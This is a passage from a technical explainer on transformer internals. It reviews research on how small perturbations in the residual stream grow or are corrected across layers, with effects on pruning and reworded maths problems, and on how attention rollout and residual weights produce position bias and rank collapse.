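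| Growth of the difference per layer | Absolute distance | Relative distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | × 21 | × 5.2 | × 27 |
| 3% | × 2.6 | × 0.63 | × 0.40 |
| None | × 1 | × 0.24 | × 0.06 |

At 3 per cent per layer, the same difference grows by one measure and shrinks by the other two.

The effect on a decision may not track any of these distances, because it also depends on direction. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) either rotated the stream in the 24-layer model Pythia-410M without changing its length or rescaled it without changing its direction. Both changes moved the stream by the same absolute distance, 5 units, or roughly a quarter of its usual length.

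By the last layer, the distance was 123.8 units after rotation and 38.9 after rescaling. Rotation also raised the loss more, by 3.76 against 0.70. But rescaling did much more damage when the model had to choose between "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs". It lowered accuracy from 89.5 to 69.1 per cent, while rotation lowered it only to 87.9 per cent. The distances don't measure how a single difference grows, because Vardhan and Teja disturbed the stream again at every layer from 8 to 15.

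### What carries a difference and what changes it

Subtracting the update equations of the two runs gives

$$\delta_{l+1} = \delta_l + c_l$$

where $c_l$ is the change in what layer $l$ adds to the stream. The residual connection supplies $\delta_l$, exactly as it was, and the sublayers supply $c_l$. This holds for differences of any size. The squared length of the new difference is

$$\lVert \delta_{l+1} \rVert^2 = \lVert \delta_l \rVert^2 + \lVert c_l \rVert^2 + 2\,\delta_l \cdot c_l$$

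A response at right angles to the difference therefore makes it longer. The difference gets shorter only if the response points against it strongly enough for the last term to outweigh $\lVert c_l \rVert^2$. A fall in absolute distance is proof that the sublayers are correcting the difference, but dilution alone can cause a fall in relative distance.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, measured how each type of component responds to very small differences in a 28-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They calculated the derivatives of each component separately:

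- *MLPs* stretched differences in at least one direction at every layer. In all but the first few layers, they also enlarged randomly oriented differences on average.
- *Attention* could also enlarge differences at every layer. With fixed attention weights, it only averages the changes at different positions and passes them through its weight matrices. It also responds in a non-linear way, because a change in the stream shifts the attention weights themselves.
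- *Normalisation* removes the part of a small difference that points along the stream and divides the rest by the stream's size.

A difference that only lengthens the stream therefore does not affect what the next sublayer computes, although the residual connection still carries it. This helps explain why rescaling and rotation had such different effects in Vardhan and Teja's experiment. Rescaling initially changes only the size of the existing stream relative to what later layers add.

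Jaca and colleagues list residual connections in their summary among the components that counteract the growth of a difference. Their equations don't support this, because the residual connection passes on the whole difference, including the part that normalisation removes from the sublayers' input.

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) measured how much of a small change each layer of Llama 3.1 8B carries forward and how much its sublayers add in response. It split each layer's matrix of derivatives into $J_l = I + R_l$, where $I$ comes from the residual connection and $R_l$ from the sublayers ($R_l$ is a matrix here, not the relative distance). The size of $R_l$ relative to $J_l$ fell from 0.963 in the early layers to 0.518 in the late ones. So after a tiny change enters a layer, most of the change that comes out is the sublayers' response in early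 layers and the carried copy in late ones. This agrees with the earlier finding that late layers depend little on each other's output.

These derivatives apply to a token with no other text to attend to, so they leave out shifts in attention between positions and differences that arrive from other positions.

### Noise injected into LLaMA-2-7B

Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, wanted to know which layers best tolerate *pruning*, the removal of weights to make a model smaller. They added random noise to the output of one layer at a time in the 32-layer model LLaMA-2-7B and let the remaining layers run normally:

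$$\tilde h_l = h_l + \eta\,\lVert h_l \rVert\,\xi$$

Here $\xi$ is random noise with a total length of one, so $\eta$ is the relative distance at the start. They recorded the relative distance at every later layer and summarised the result with a *drift ratio*,

$$r_l = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{R_L}{R_l}\right]$$

which divides the relative distance at the last layer by the distance at the injection layer and averages over a set of texts. A ratio above 1 means that later layers amplified the noise, and a ratio below 1 means that they absorbed it.

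With $\eta = 0.01$, about the size of the error that pruning causes, noise from early layers generally grew, while noise from middle and late layers shrank steadily. The cosine distance fell too. Layers only a few positions apart could have quite different drift ratios, so depth alone didn't determine the outcome. When Jing and colleagues reduced $\eta$ to 0.0001 and injected the noise at layers 1, 12 and 24, the relative distance grew to the end in every case. The change from growth to shrinkage between these two noise sizes was gradual.

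They interpret the shrinkage at 0.01 as active correction, in which the network steers the residual stream back towards its normal course. The shrinkage alone doesn't establish this, because dilution would lower both the relative and the cosine distance even if no layer responded to the noise. But dilution would affect the smaller noise just as much, and that noise grew. This contrast is the evidence that the layers respond differently to large and small disturbances.

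Jing and colleagues also used the drift ratio to adjust two existing pruning methods, removing more weights from layers whose noise was absorbed and fewer from layers whose noise was amplified. In one test on LLaMA-2-7B, with 70 per cent of the weights removed, this lowered the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) from 30.55 to 23.19, while a random adjustment raised it to 36.72. The gains were usually smaller in other models, and in LLaMA-2-13B the adjustment made most results slightly worse. The researchers tuned the strength of the adjustment on the same dataset they used for these scores, but they tuned the random version the same way.

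### Linear growth, non-linear correction and rounding

Jing and colleagues suggest that tiny differences grow because the network acts on them almost linearly. Each layer multiplies the difference by the layer's matrix of derivatives, as in the exact path formula for very small changes, and if these matrices tend to stretch vectors, the growth compounds. A larger difference engages the network's non-linear parts, which can limit or reverse the growth as normalisation rescales the stream, softmax redistributes attention, and activation functions flatten out.

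A single-number example shows how one layer can do both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every layer changes a relative distance $d$ to

$$1.1\,d - 2000\,d^3$$

At $d = 0.0001$, the second term is negligible and the difference grows by 10 per cent. At $d = 0.01$, the second term removes 0.002, leaving 0.009, a fall of 10 per cent. Over 32 layers, the small difference grows to about 0.002, while the large one shrinks and settles near 0.007. Absorption therefore limits the difference in this example but does not remove it.

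Rounding may cause part of the growth at 0.0001. Jing and colleagues used 16-bit arithmetic, in which neighbouring numbers are between 0.05 and 0.1 per cent apart. Noise of 0.01 per cent is smaller than this gap, so it leaves some entries of the stream unchanged and moves others by a whole step. Every later layer can then round the two runs differently, which creates new differences. The researchers argue that the smooth transition between the two sizes rules out numerical artefacts, but rounding should also produce a smooth transition, because it would matter less and less as the noise increased.

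*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) shows that tiny disturbances can give a misleading picture of a model's sensitivity. The experiments, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B in higher-precision 32-bit arithmetic, found three ranges of disturbance size. The smallest disturbances disappeared in rounding, so the output was identical to the last bit. Slightly larger ones set off rounding errors that dominated the result. The output reflected the model's real sensitivity only when the disturbances were larger still.

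A difference of size 0.1 grew most in the directions predicted from the derivatives. At $10^{-10}$, differences grew similarly in all directions, including those where almost no response was predicted. In one measurement, the model appeared to stretch a disturbance more than 900-fold, although the maximum calculated from the derivatives is 615. When Islam and colleagues averaged over 100 slightly varied runs, the estimate fell to about 600. At lower precision, the unreliable range shifted to larger disturbances, which is a reason for caution about Jing and colleagues' smaller noise level.

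Jaca and colleagues measured the limit in 16-bit arithmetic. When the initial disturbance was smaller than about 0.0005, its size no longer affected the difference between runs. Above that, the difference was almost exactly proportional to the initial disturbance, with a fitted exponent of 0.993 (1 would be perfect proportionality). This supports the idea that small differences grow linearly.

However, Jaca and colleagues' results also suggest that shrinkage doesn't require a large disturbance. The difference grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle of the model and fell in the last layers. They think the late fall occurs as the model settles on a next token. In Jing and colleagues' test with small noise, by contrast, the relative distance grew to the end. The two studies used different models and introduced their disturbances at different points, and neither group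 explains why the results differ.

### Why direction matters

Most random directions in the residual stream probably don't correspond to anything a model represents, so random noise may be a poor guide to the effect of a meaningful change. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) compared random directions with meaningful ones. They found each meaningful direction by subtracting a model's average state on one set of prompts from its average state on a matching set, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" for gender. They rotated the layer 2 stream towards such a direction by increasing angles and measured the absolute distance between the original and rotated runs at the second-to-last layer.

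The output barely changed at small angles, a pattern known as an *activation plateau*. It changed much more at wider angles, and typically more for meaningful directions than for random ones.

A model might simply be more sensitive in some directions than in others, so the researchers also tested mixtures of two directions. They modelled the response to a disturbance $v$ as a function of

$$\sum_i w_i\,\lvert f_i \cdot v \rvert^{\,p}$$

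where each $f_i$ is a candidate direction and $w_i$ is the model's sensitivity to it. If $p = 2$, a mixture has as much effect as either direction alone, once one allows for their different sensitivities. If $p$ is greater than 2, the mixture has less effect, which suggests that the model treats the individual directions as special.

In Gemma-2-9B, the median exponent was 2.30 for the meaningful directions. It was 2.02 both for random directions and for differences between randomly paired states, which resemble real activity but have no common meaning. Five other models gave similar results for meaningful directions. The effect is modest. At $p = 2.3$, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be only about 5 per cent larger to produce the same response as either one alone, since $2^{1/2 - 1/2.3} \approx 1.05$.

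Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this as a sign of *error correction*. Models are thought to represent more features than their streams have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap slightly, and each active feature also produces a small signal along other features' directions. The network needs to suppress these small signals without suppressing the active features. In a small artificial network that does this with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the test directions away from the true feature directions.

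They acknowledge that the plateaus could have another cause, such as a general tendency for the model to return unusual states to their normal range. In preliminary work, their search for directions with the highest exponent also turned up some that didn't behave like features.

These plateaus don't contradict the growth that Jing and colleagues observed, because the small disturbances in these studies differ greatly in size. Rotating the stream by 10 degrees moves it by about 17 per cent of its length, while noise of 1 per cent corresponds to a rotation of about 0.6 degrees. A response can look flat on a scale of tens of degrees and still be several times larger than the disturbance that caused it.

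The derivatives also show that direction matters for very small differences. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the matrices of Llama 3.1 8B's layers together to see how a tiny change at the start would affect the end. They summarised the product by its *effective rank*,

$$\exp\!\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the amounts by which the matrix stretches vectors in a set of perpendicular directions. The result is roughly the number of directions that account for most of the stretching. It was 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together, in a stream with 4,096 dimensions. In OLMo 3 7B, it was about 326 before training and about 42 afterwards, so training accounts for much of the concentration.

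All but about seven directions contribute little to the total stretching, but a change in one of these weaker directions can still reach the output and may affect a close decision. Fernando and Guitchounts' claim that only about seven directions "survive end-to-end" is therefore too strong.

They also report that only 17 to 30 per cent of the eigenvalues in layers 5 to 19 were larger than 1. A matrix can enlarge a vector even when all its eigenvalues are below 1, so this doesn't settle whether most differences shrink there. For example, a layer that turns the pair $(x, y)$ into $(0.9x + 5y,\ 0.9y)$ has both eigenvalues equal to 0.9, yet it turns $(0, 1)$ into $(5, 0.9)$, which is about five times as long. Overlap of this kind contributes a lot to the concentration in Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers removed it from the matrices and kept the eigenvalues, the effective rank of the whole product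 rose from 7.1 to 45.4.

### Shrinking differences that still change the answer

A difference can fade from its original direction after other layers have already used it. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added vectors for concepts such as "origami" to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at the tokens of one of ten sentences. They then asked the model which sentence they had altered. When they added the vectors at layer 2, the model chose correctly up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. When they added them beyond about layer 8, its accuracy was near chance.

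Meanwhile, the cosine similarity between the altered and normal streams returned towards 1, and the difference along the injected direction shrank roughly exponentially. Dilution cannot explain this shrinkage, because the difference was measured in absolute terms. Later sublayers must have written updates that opposed the injected vector, so this is the clearest evidence of active correction in a language model among these experiments.

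The effect on the answer grew even as the injected vector faded. In a version with five sentences and an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in layer 3 shifted their attention from the final position towards the altered sentence. When Hahami and colleagues applied the logit lens at the final position, it identified the right sentence 28 per cent of the time at layer 4, 60 per cent at layer 12 and 72 per cent at layer 20. Tracking only the injected direction would have wrongly suggested that the model was recovering from the disturbance.

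Hahami and colleagues attribute the failure of late injections partly to this fading and partly to having too few layers left to move the information and turn it into an answer. The second explanation fits the results better, because a late injection passes through fewer layers that could weaken it.

Their study also shows that a shift in a logit difference may have little to do with the question. When the researchers asked the model whether they had injected a thought, injections at layer 0 moved the logits towards "yes" by up to 3.19. The same injections moved them by 3.22 for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

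Ordinary input errors show a similar gap between distance and outcome. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, added typing errors, scanning errors and sound-alike words to test questions for five models. They measured the cosine distance between each model's average state on the clean and the altered text. In Phi-3.5, between 34 and 60 per cent of the initial distance had disappeared by the last layer, equivalent to a fall of about 19 to 37 per cent in relative distance. Gemma-2-9B also partly recovered. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B barely recovered, except from sound-alike words. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family accumulated more divergence in their later layers than smaller ones.

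Models that recover do not necessarily make fewer mistakes. In a test with three further kinds of typing error, the final distance was about five times as large in Llama-3-8B as in Phi-3.5, yet Llama-3-8B still solved 87 to 90 per cent of the maths problems it had solved in their clean form, while Phi-3.5 solved only 60 to 72 per cent. Distance was more informative within a single model. In Phi-3.5, divergence was greater on the problems that the model got wrong because of the typing errors, but for most kinds of error this difference became visible only in the last third of the layers.

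### Reworded maths problems

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) provide some of the most direct evidence that growing differences cause wrong answers, in *Fragile Reasoning*. They reworded 677 school-level maths problems from the GSM8K test set without changing the solutions. In 341 they replaced the characters' names, and in 336 they changed the format of numbers, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a pair as *flipped* if a model solved the original and failed the reworded version.

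| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped, all pairs | 45.1% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| Flipped, new names | 27.3% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| Flipped, new number format | 63.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Amplification index, flipped pairs | 0.616 | 0.548 | 0.500 |
| Amplification index, stable pairs | 0.545 | 0.511 | 0.472 |
| Accuracy of the index as a predictor (AUC) | 0.679 | 0.593 | 0.560 |
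| Flipped answers restored by patching | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The flip rates count only right answers that became wrong. Rewording may also have corrected some wrong answers, in which case the rates overstate any fall in accuracy. Mistral-7B's rate of 63 per cent is also surprisingly high for a change as slight as "5 dollars", so the scoring is worth checking. Labiosa and colleagues found in their own maths tests that a length limit had cut off some solutions, which then counted as empty. When they raised the limit, an apparent gain of 7.3 percentage points from one of their methods became a loss of 3.5.

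Han and colleagues applied the logit lens at each layer and compared the predictions for the original and reworded problems using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. In Mistral-7B, the average divergence for flipped pairs was about 1.7 times that for stable pairs at layer 4, and 9.9 times at the last layer. The researchers conclude that small differences cascade through the layers until they change the answer.

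The ratio of 9.9 is weak evidence for this. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual output, and the researchers selected the flipped pairs because their answers differed, so a large divergence there is almost inevitable. The selection affects the ratio of 1.7 at layer 4 less, but the logit lens misses much of what early layers contain, so the runs may already have differed by far more than this ratio indicates. The ratio could also have risen partly because the model corrected the divergence in stable pairs, keeping it low.

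A better test is whether growth from layer to layer predicts which answers flip. Han and colleagues' *Cascading Amplification Index* is the share of layers at which the divergence increases, counted from the first layer $l_0$ at which the two runs have different top-ranked tokens:

$$\text{CAI} = \frac{1}{L - l_0}\sum_{l=l_0}^{L-1} \mathbf{1}[\Delta_{l+1} > \Delta_l]$$

Here $\Delta_l$ is the divergence at layer $l$, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The index was slightly higher for flipped pairs in all three models. The AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair has a higher index than a randomly chosen stable pair, so guessing would give 0.5. The index predicted flips only weakly, even in Mistral-7B, where its AUC was highest (0.679). In Qwen2.5-7B, the layer at which the top-ranked tokens first differed was a better predictor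 (0.605) than the index (0.560).

The index counts a tiny increase the same as a tenfold one, which may be one reason it is a weak predictor. It also includes the last layers, so some of its predictive power may come from the selection of flipped pairs.

Differences can also grow from token to token as a model writes out its solution. In about 90 per cent of Jaca and colleagues' comparisons, two slightly different runs first produced identical text. Then one token differed, that token became part of the model's input, and the two texts quickly diverged. Rewording a problem could lead to a wrong answer in the same way, by changing one close choice between tokens early in the solution, even if the difference doesn't grow unusually across the layers at any single step.

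Han and colleagues also copied internal states from the original run into the reworded one, at the tokens where the two differed. This restored the right answer in 43 of 60 flipped cases in Llama-3-8B, but in only 3 in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. They infer that failures in Llama-3-8B pass through a narrow bottleneck, whereas in the other two models they spread over many routes. Some of this contrast may instead arise because the copying method, called patching, works less well on those two models. Labiosa and colleagues tested patching by replacing the states at all layers at once, which should restore nearly every answer. It restored 90 per cent in Llama-3-8B, but only 67 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and at most 65 per cent in Mistral-7B, so they treated patching results for the last two models as exploratory.

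Even in Llama-3-8B, Han and colleagues repaired only 12.2 per cent of the flipped answers when they added the same correction, the average difference between original and reworded runs, to the stream for every problem. Patching uses each problem's own original state, so the gap between the two results suggests that the harmful difference varies considerably from problem to problem.

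## Which input tokens gain influence as layers are stacked

Before the first layer, the residual stream at the last position holds only the last token's embedding. By the last layer, it must hold the information from the whole text that the model uses to predict the next token. Attention adds information from other positions, while residual connections preserve what is already in the stream. Over dozens of layers, the balance between the two gives some positions more influence than others, regardless of which tokens occupy them.

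### Rollout

*Rollout* estimates each token's influence by treating every layer as a weighted average over positions. Number the layers from 1, and let $A_l$ be the matrix of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over heads, so that row $t$ lists how much position $t$ draws from each position. Let $\lambda_l$ be the weight of attention relative to the residual connection. Then

$$R_l = (1-\lambda_l)\,I + \lambda_l A_l, \qquad P = R_L \cdots R_2 R_1$$

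The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection, which lets each position keep its own vector. The last row of $P$ gives each input token's estimated share in the final prediction, and the shares add up to one.

The product also describes a random walk down through the layers. The walker starts at the last position, above the top layer. At each layer it stays put with probability $1-\lambda_l$, and otherwise jumps to a position chosen at random in proportion to the attention weights. A token's share is the probability that the walker ends on it. The causal mask rules out jumps to later positions, so a walker that reaches the first token stays there.

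Take three tokens and two layers, and suppose that each position attends equally to itself and everything before it:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0\\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 \end{pmatrix}$$

Without residual connections ($\lambda = 1$), the walker can reach token 1 by jumping there directly, by going through token 2, or by landing on token 3 again first. These routes have a total probability of $\tfrac13 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13 = \tfrac{11}{18}$. Tokens 2 and 3 have probabilities $\tfrac{5}{18}$ and $\tfrac{2}{18}$, so influence falls from the first token to the last.

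With $\lambda = \tfrac12$, the matrix for each layer becomes

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac34 & 0\\ \tfrac16 & \tfrac16 & \tfrac23 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the last row of $R^2$ is $\tfrac{23}{72}, \tfrac{17}{72}, \tfrac{32}{72}$. The last token now has the largest share and the middle token the smallest, which makes the profile U-shaped. Adding layers changes it again:

| Layers | $\lambda$ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
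|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 61.1% | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 31.9% | 23.6% | 44.4% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 56.5% | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| 12 | 0.5 | 94.4% | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| 12 | 0.1 | 35.6% | 20.7% | 43.7% |

At $\lambda = 0.5$, the U-shape is gone after four layers, and the first token has nearly all the influence after twelve. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.1 brings the U-shape back. Any conclusion from rollout about a deep model therefore depends heavily on the value of $\lambda$.

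### Where the weight of one half came from

Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, with $\lambda = \tfrac12$ in every layer. They added the identity matrix to the attention matrix and halved the sum so that each row would again add up to one. The value of one-half therefore comes from this rescaling rather than from a measurement.

"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tested attention rollout on a six-layer model that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. The test blanked out one input token at a time and compared the effect on the prediction with the token's estimated importance. At the top layer, the rank correlation was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention weights. On a larger model that classified the sentiment of sentences, rollout's correlation with gradient-based importance scores was only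 0.13.

Both models could attend to text before and after a position. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would be biased towards the first tokens in a causal model, and recommended correcting for this. Later researchers have instead treated this bias as a possible property of the models themselves.

The first careful measurements showed that one half was far too high, at least for masked language models, which fill in blanks using the text on both sides. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) split each attention block's output into a part from other positions and a part from the position itself. They defined the mixing ratio as the length of the first part divided by the sum of both lengths.

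In BERT-base, the mixing ratio is 97 per cent when estimated from attention weights alone. It falls to 85 per cent when the calculation includes the lengths of the vectors that attention copies, since a head can attend strongly to a token but copy very little from it. Including the residual connection lowers the ratio to 22 per cent, and including normalisation lowers it to 19 per cent. With all of these included, the ratio in RoBERTa-base was 16 per cent. Abnar and Zuidema's rule implies 48 to 49 per cent for both models.

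This difference compounds with depth. A position that keeps 81 per cent of its content at each of 12 layers has about 8 per cent left at the end, compared with only 0.03 per cent for one that keeps 51 per cent. These figures are rough, because the lengths of vectors don't simply multiply. The ratio in BERT-base ranged from 1 to 61 per cent across tokens and layers, so no single weight describes the model well.

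### Attention without residual connections

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that in a network made only of attention layers, without residual connections, the vectors at different positions quickly become identical, provided that the weights are not too large. The bound on the difference remaining after $L$ layers contains the original difference raised to the power $3^L$. Ignoring constant factors, a difference of 0.5 would fall to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than a hundred-millionth after three.

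The collapse is so fast because, as the vectors become more alike, different positions attend in more similar ways, and the next layer averages the vectors even more evenly. Researchers call the result *rank collapse* because a matrix whose rows are all the same has rank one.

Residual connections counteract this by adding paths that skip most of the averaging, including the identity path, which skips all of it. Dong and colleagues proved only that a network with residual connections avoids collapse for infinitely many settings of the weights. In their experiments, though, residual connections did the most to prevent collapse. MLPs slowed it, and normalisation made no difference.

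Rank collapse makes all positions alike without determining which input token they end up resembling. For causal models, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that it is the first. In an attention-only network of $t$ layers, the share of any token $j$ after the first is at most

$$C\,\big(1-(j-1)\,\epsilon\big)^{t}$$

where $C$ and $\epsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. The reason is that softmax never gives a visible position a weight of exactly zero. If the model's weights are bounded, every position gives the first token at least $\epsilon$ of its attention at every layer. The walker therefore has a fixed minimum chance of reaching the first token at each step, and never leaves it afterwards.

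Restricting each position to a short window of preceding tokens slows this collapse but doesn't stop it. A *positional encoding*, which gives the model information about where tokens are, doesn't stop it either, even if it favours nearby tokens. Wu and colleagues analysed a scheme that lowers each attention score by $m$ for every token of distance. After $t$ layers, the most influential token should be roughly $t/(e^m-1)$ positions back. With $m = 0.5$ and 32 layers, that is about 49 tokens, and the distance grows with each layer. Their theorem determines how influence varies with position only up to constant factors, so the formula shows the trend but may not give the exact position.

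Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks to look up the label of an item in a list of eight. When the answer was equally likely to be anywhere in the list, deeper networks were more biased toward early positions. This fits the theory, but large language models with dozens of layers clearly use more than the first token of a text. The paper leaves this discrepancy as an open problem.

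### A measured weight for each layer

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, resolve the discrepancy by measuring $\lambda$ in every layer. If $x$ is the residual stream before attention and $a$ is what attention adds, both taken over all positions together, their formula is

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert x+a\rVert + \lVert a\rVert - \lVert x\rVert}{2\,\lVert x+a\rVert}$$

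This is the average of two measures of how much attention contributes to the new stream's length. Attention contributes $\lVert a \rVert$ if we count it first, and $\lVert x+a\rVert - \lVert x\rVert$ if we count it after the existing stream.

Suppose the stream has a length of 10 and the attention output a length of 3. Then $\lambda$ is 0.23 if the two point the same way, 0.16 if they are perpendicular, and 0 if they are exactly opposed. The last value is hard to justify, because an attention output that cancels almost a third of the stream has a real effect, yet the formula counts it as no mixing.

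Herasimchyk and colleagues then prove how three features of a transformer shift the rollout profile:

- *Causal masking* favours early tokens, because each extra layer gives the walker another chance to move back and none to move forward.
- *Residual connections* favour recent tokens. The lower $\lambda$ is, the more likely the walker is to stay near the end.
- *Positional encodings* that favour nearby tokens also help recent ones, because they make the jumps shorter.

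The proofs assume that later positions attend, on the whole, at least as far towards the end of the text as earlier positions do. Exceptions were rare and very small in the attention patterns of real models.

These forces often produce a U-shape but don't guarantee one. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token counterexample in which the second and third positions attend almost entirely to the second token. The first, second and third tokens have about 2, 84 and 14 per cent of the influence, respectively.

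Their main theorem concerns a network with infinitely many layers. Under assumptions like those of Wu and colleagues, the outcome depends on the sum of the mixing weights:

$$\sum_{l=1}^{\infty} \lambda_l < \infty \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no collapse}, \qquad \sum_{l=1}^{\infty} \lambda_l = \infty \;\Rightarrow\; \text{collapse onto the first token}$$

The sum is the expected number of times the walker follows the attention weights instead of staying put. If $\lambda_l = 1/l^2$, the sum approaches about 1.64 as layers are added, and later tokens keep some influence. If $\lambda_l = 1/l$, the sum grows without limit, and the first token's share of the influence approaches 100%. The same happens with any constant $\lambda$ above zero, so residual connections alone do not prevent collapse in the limit.

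Every real model has finitely many layers and therefore a finite sum, so the theorem can't sort real models into two kinds. For real models, the size of the sum matters instead. With 36 layers and $\lambda = 0.05$, the sum is 1.8, and the walker has a 16 per cent chance of never passing through attention. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the sum is 18, and the chance is about one in 69 billion.

### Comparison with measured influence

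To test the theory, Herasimchyk and colleagues compared rollout with the measured influence of each position in ten language models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. They tested each model on 256-token passages from three collections of text, for a total of 30 settings. They measured influence mainly by the gradient of the top-ranked token's probability with respect to each input embedding, averaged over many passages.

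The profiles were compared using the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance one would have to move influence along the text to turn one profile into the other. Distances are given as fractions of the text's length. The mean distance was 0.09, or about 23 tokens, with measured values of $\lambda$, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only rule and 0.60 for the fixed weight of one half.

The older rules are weak baselines, however, because they put almost all influence on the first token in models this deep. A flat profile, which gives every token equal influence, can never be more than 0.5 away from any other profile, so it would have beaten both rules on average. The 0.09 result is good in absolute terms, but the 85 per cent improvement that Herasimchyk and colleagues report mostly reflects how weak the older rules are.

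Other checks also support the theory. When the researchers measured influence by setting one embedding at a time to zero, the mean distance was 0.10, while the two measures of influence differed by 0.06. On passages of 2,048 tokens, measured weights still gave the closest match in all ten models, though the fixed weight of one half was nearly as good in two (for example, 0.15 against 0.14 in BLOOM-7B1).

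The match depends on how one calculates $\lambda$. A simpler formula, $\lVert a\rVert / (\lVert x\rVert + \lVert a\rVert)$, raised the mean distance from 0.10 to 0.24 on one of the text collections. It fit worse for all five models that use *rotary positional encoding* (RoPE), which rotates query and key vectors by an angle that depends on their position. But it fit better for three of the five that use *ALiBi*, the kind of distance penalty that Wu and colleagues analysed. Neither formula follows from the theory, so one has to choose between them by how well they fit.

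In the most demanding test, the researchers multiplied the output of every attention sublayer by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models and predicted how influence would shift, using only measurements from the unaltered models. They predicted the direction correctly in all 24 cases, which covered both ends of the text, although four of the measured shifts were too small to distinguish from zero. The predicted sizes were well off. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, they predicted that weaker attention would raise the last 26 tokens' share of influence by 5.3 percentage points, but it rose by only 2.2. The calculation holds attention patterns fixed, whereas later layers in the real model respond to the change.

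For ALiBi models, the calculation depends on the text's content only through the measured $\lambda$, so the match is good evidence that the average profile comes largely from the architecture. The evidence is weaker for RoPE models because their calculation used both attention patterns and copied vectors from real text. Removing content from it would have removed the positional signal too.

### A U-shape before training

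Because Herasimchyk and colleagues measure $\lambda$ in trained models, their results can't show whether the U-shape exists before training. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) makes this objection to an earlier version of their paper and derives a profile for untrained models.

With random initial weights, queries and keys are unrelated, so each position attends about equally to itself and everything before it, as in the three-token example. RoPE doesn't change this, because rotating random vectors leaves them just as random. Chowdhury also assumes the same mixing weight $\alpha$ in every layer.

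Let $x$ be a token's position as a fraction of a very long text, so that 0 is the beginning and 1 is the end. After one layer of pure attention, the last position draws equally on all tokens. After two, a token at $x$ can also act through any position $y$ between $x$ and 1. Position $y$ spreads its attention over the fraction $y$ of the text, so the token's influence is

$$\int_x^1 \frac{1}{y}\,dy = \ln\frac{1}{x}$$

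which grows without limit towards the beginning of the text. Repeating this step and allowing paths to skip layers gives the profile for $L$ layers:

$$\rho(x) = (1-\alpha)^L\,\delta(1-x) + \sum_{r=1}^{L} \binom{L}{r}\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{L-r}\,\frac{1}{(r-1)!}\left(\ln\frac1x\right)^{r-1}$$

Here $r$ is the number of layers where a path goes through attention. The first term is the identity path, and $\delta(1-x)$ puts all of its weight on the last token.

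Chowdhury compared the formula with gradients in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B on inputs of 2,048 tokens. The two had a rank correlation of 0.99 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.02. The profiles with and without RoPE also had a rank correlation of 0.99, so distance-based positional encoding cannot be the cause of the shape before training. Untrained GPT-2 models, which encode positions differently, showed the same general pattern.

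A rank correlation of 0.99 is weak evidence for the peak at the end, though. The formula predicts that influence falls steadily over the first 2,047 tokens, and a theory that got this right but missed the last token completely would score almost as well. The formula also places the lowest point just before the last token rather than in the middle of the text, so strictly it predicts one influential token at the end and very little influence for its neighbours. Trained models usually give weight to a broader group of recent tokens.

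Chowdhury compared the untrained and trained model on 200 documents. Training spread the peak in influence at the end of the input over the last 10 to 15 per cent of tokens. It also added sharp local peaks. When Chowdhury concatenated 300-token excerpts from different documents, these peaks appeared at the boundaries between excerpts. The ratio between the highest and lowest influence rose from about 100 to about 1,000. Chowdhury concludes that training fails to overcome the initial shape, but the tenfold increase in this ratio suggests that training also deepens it.

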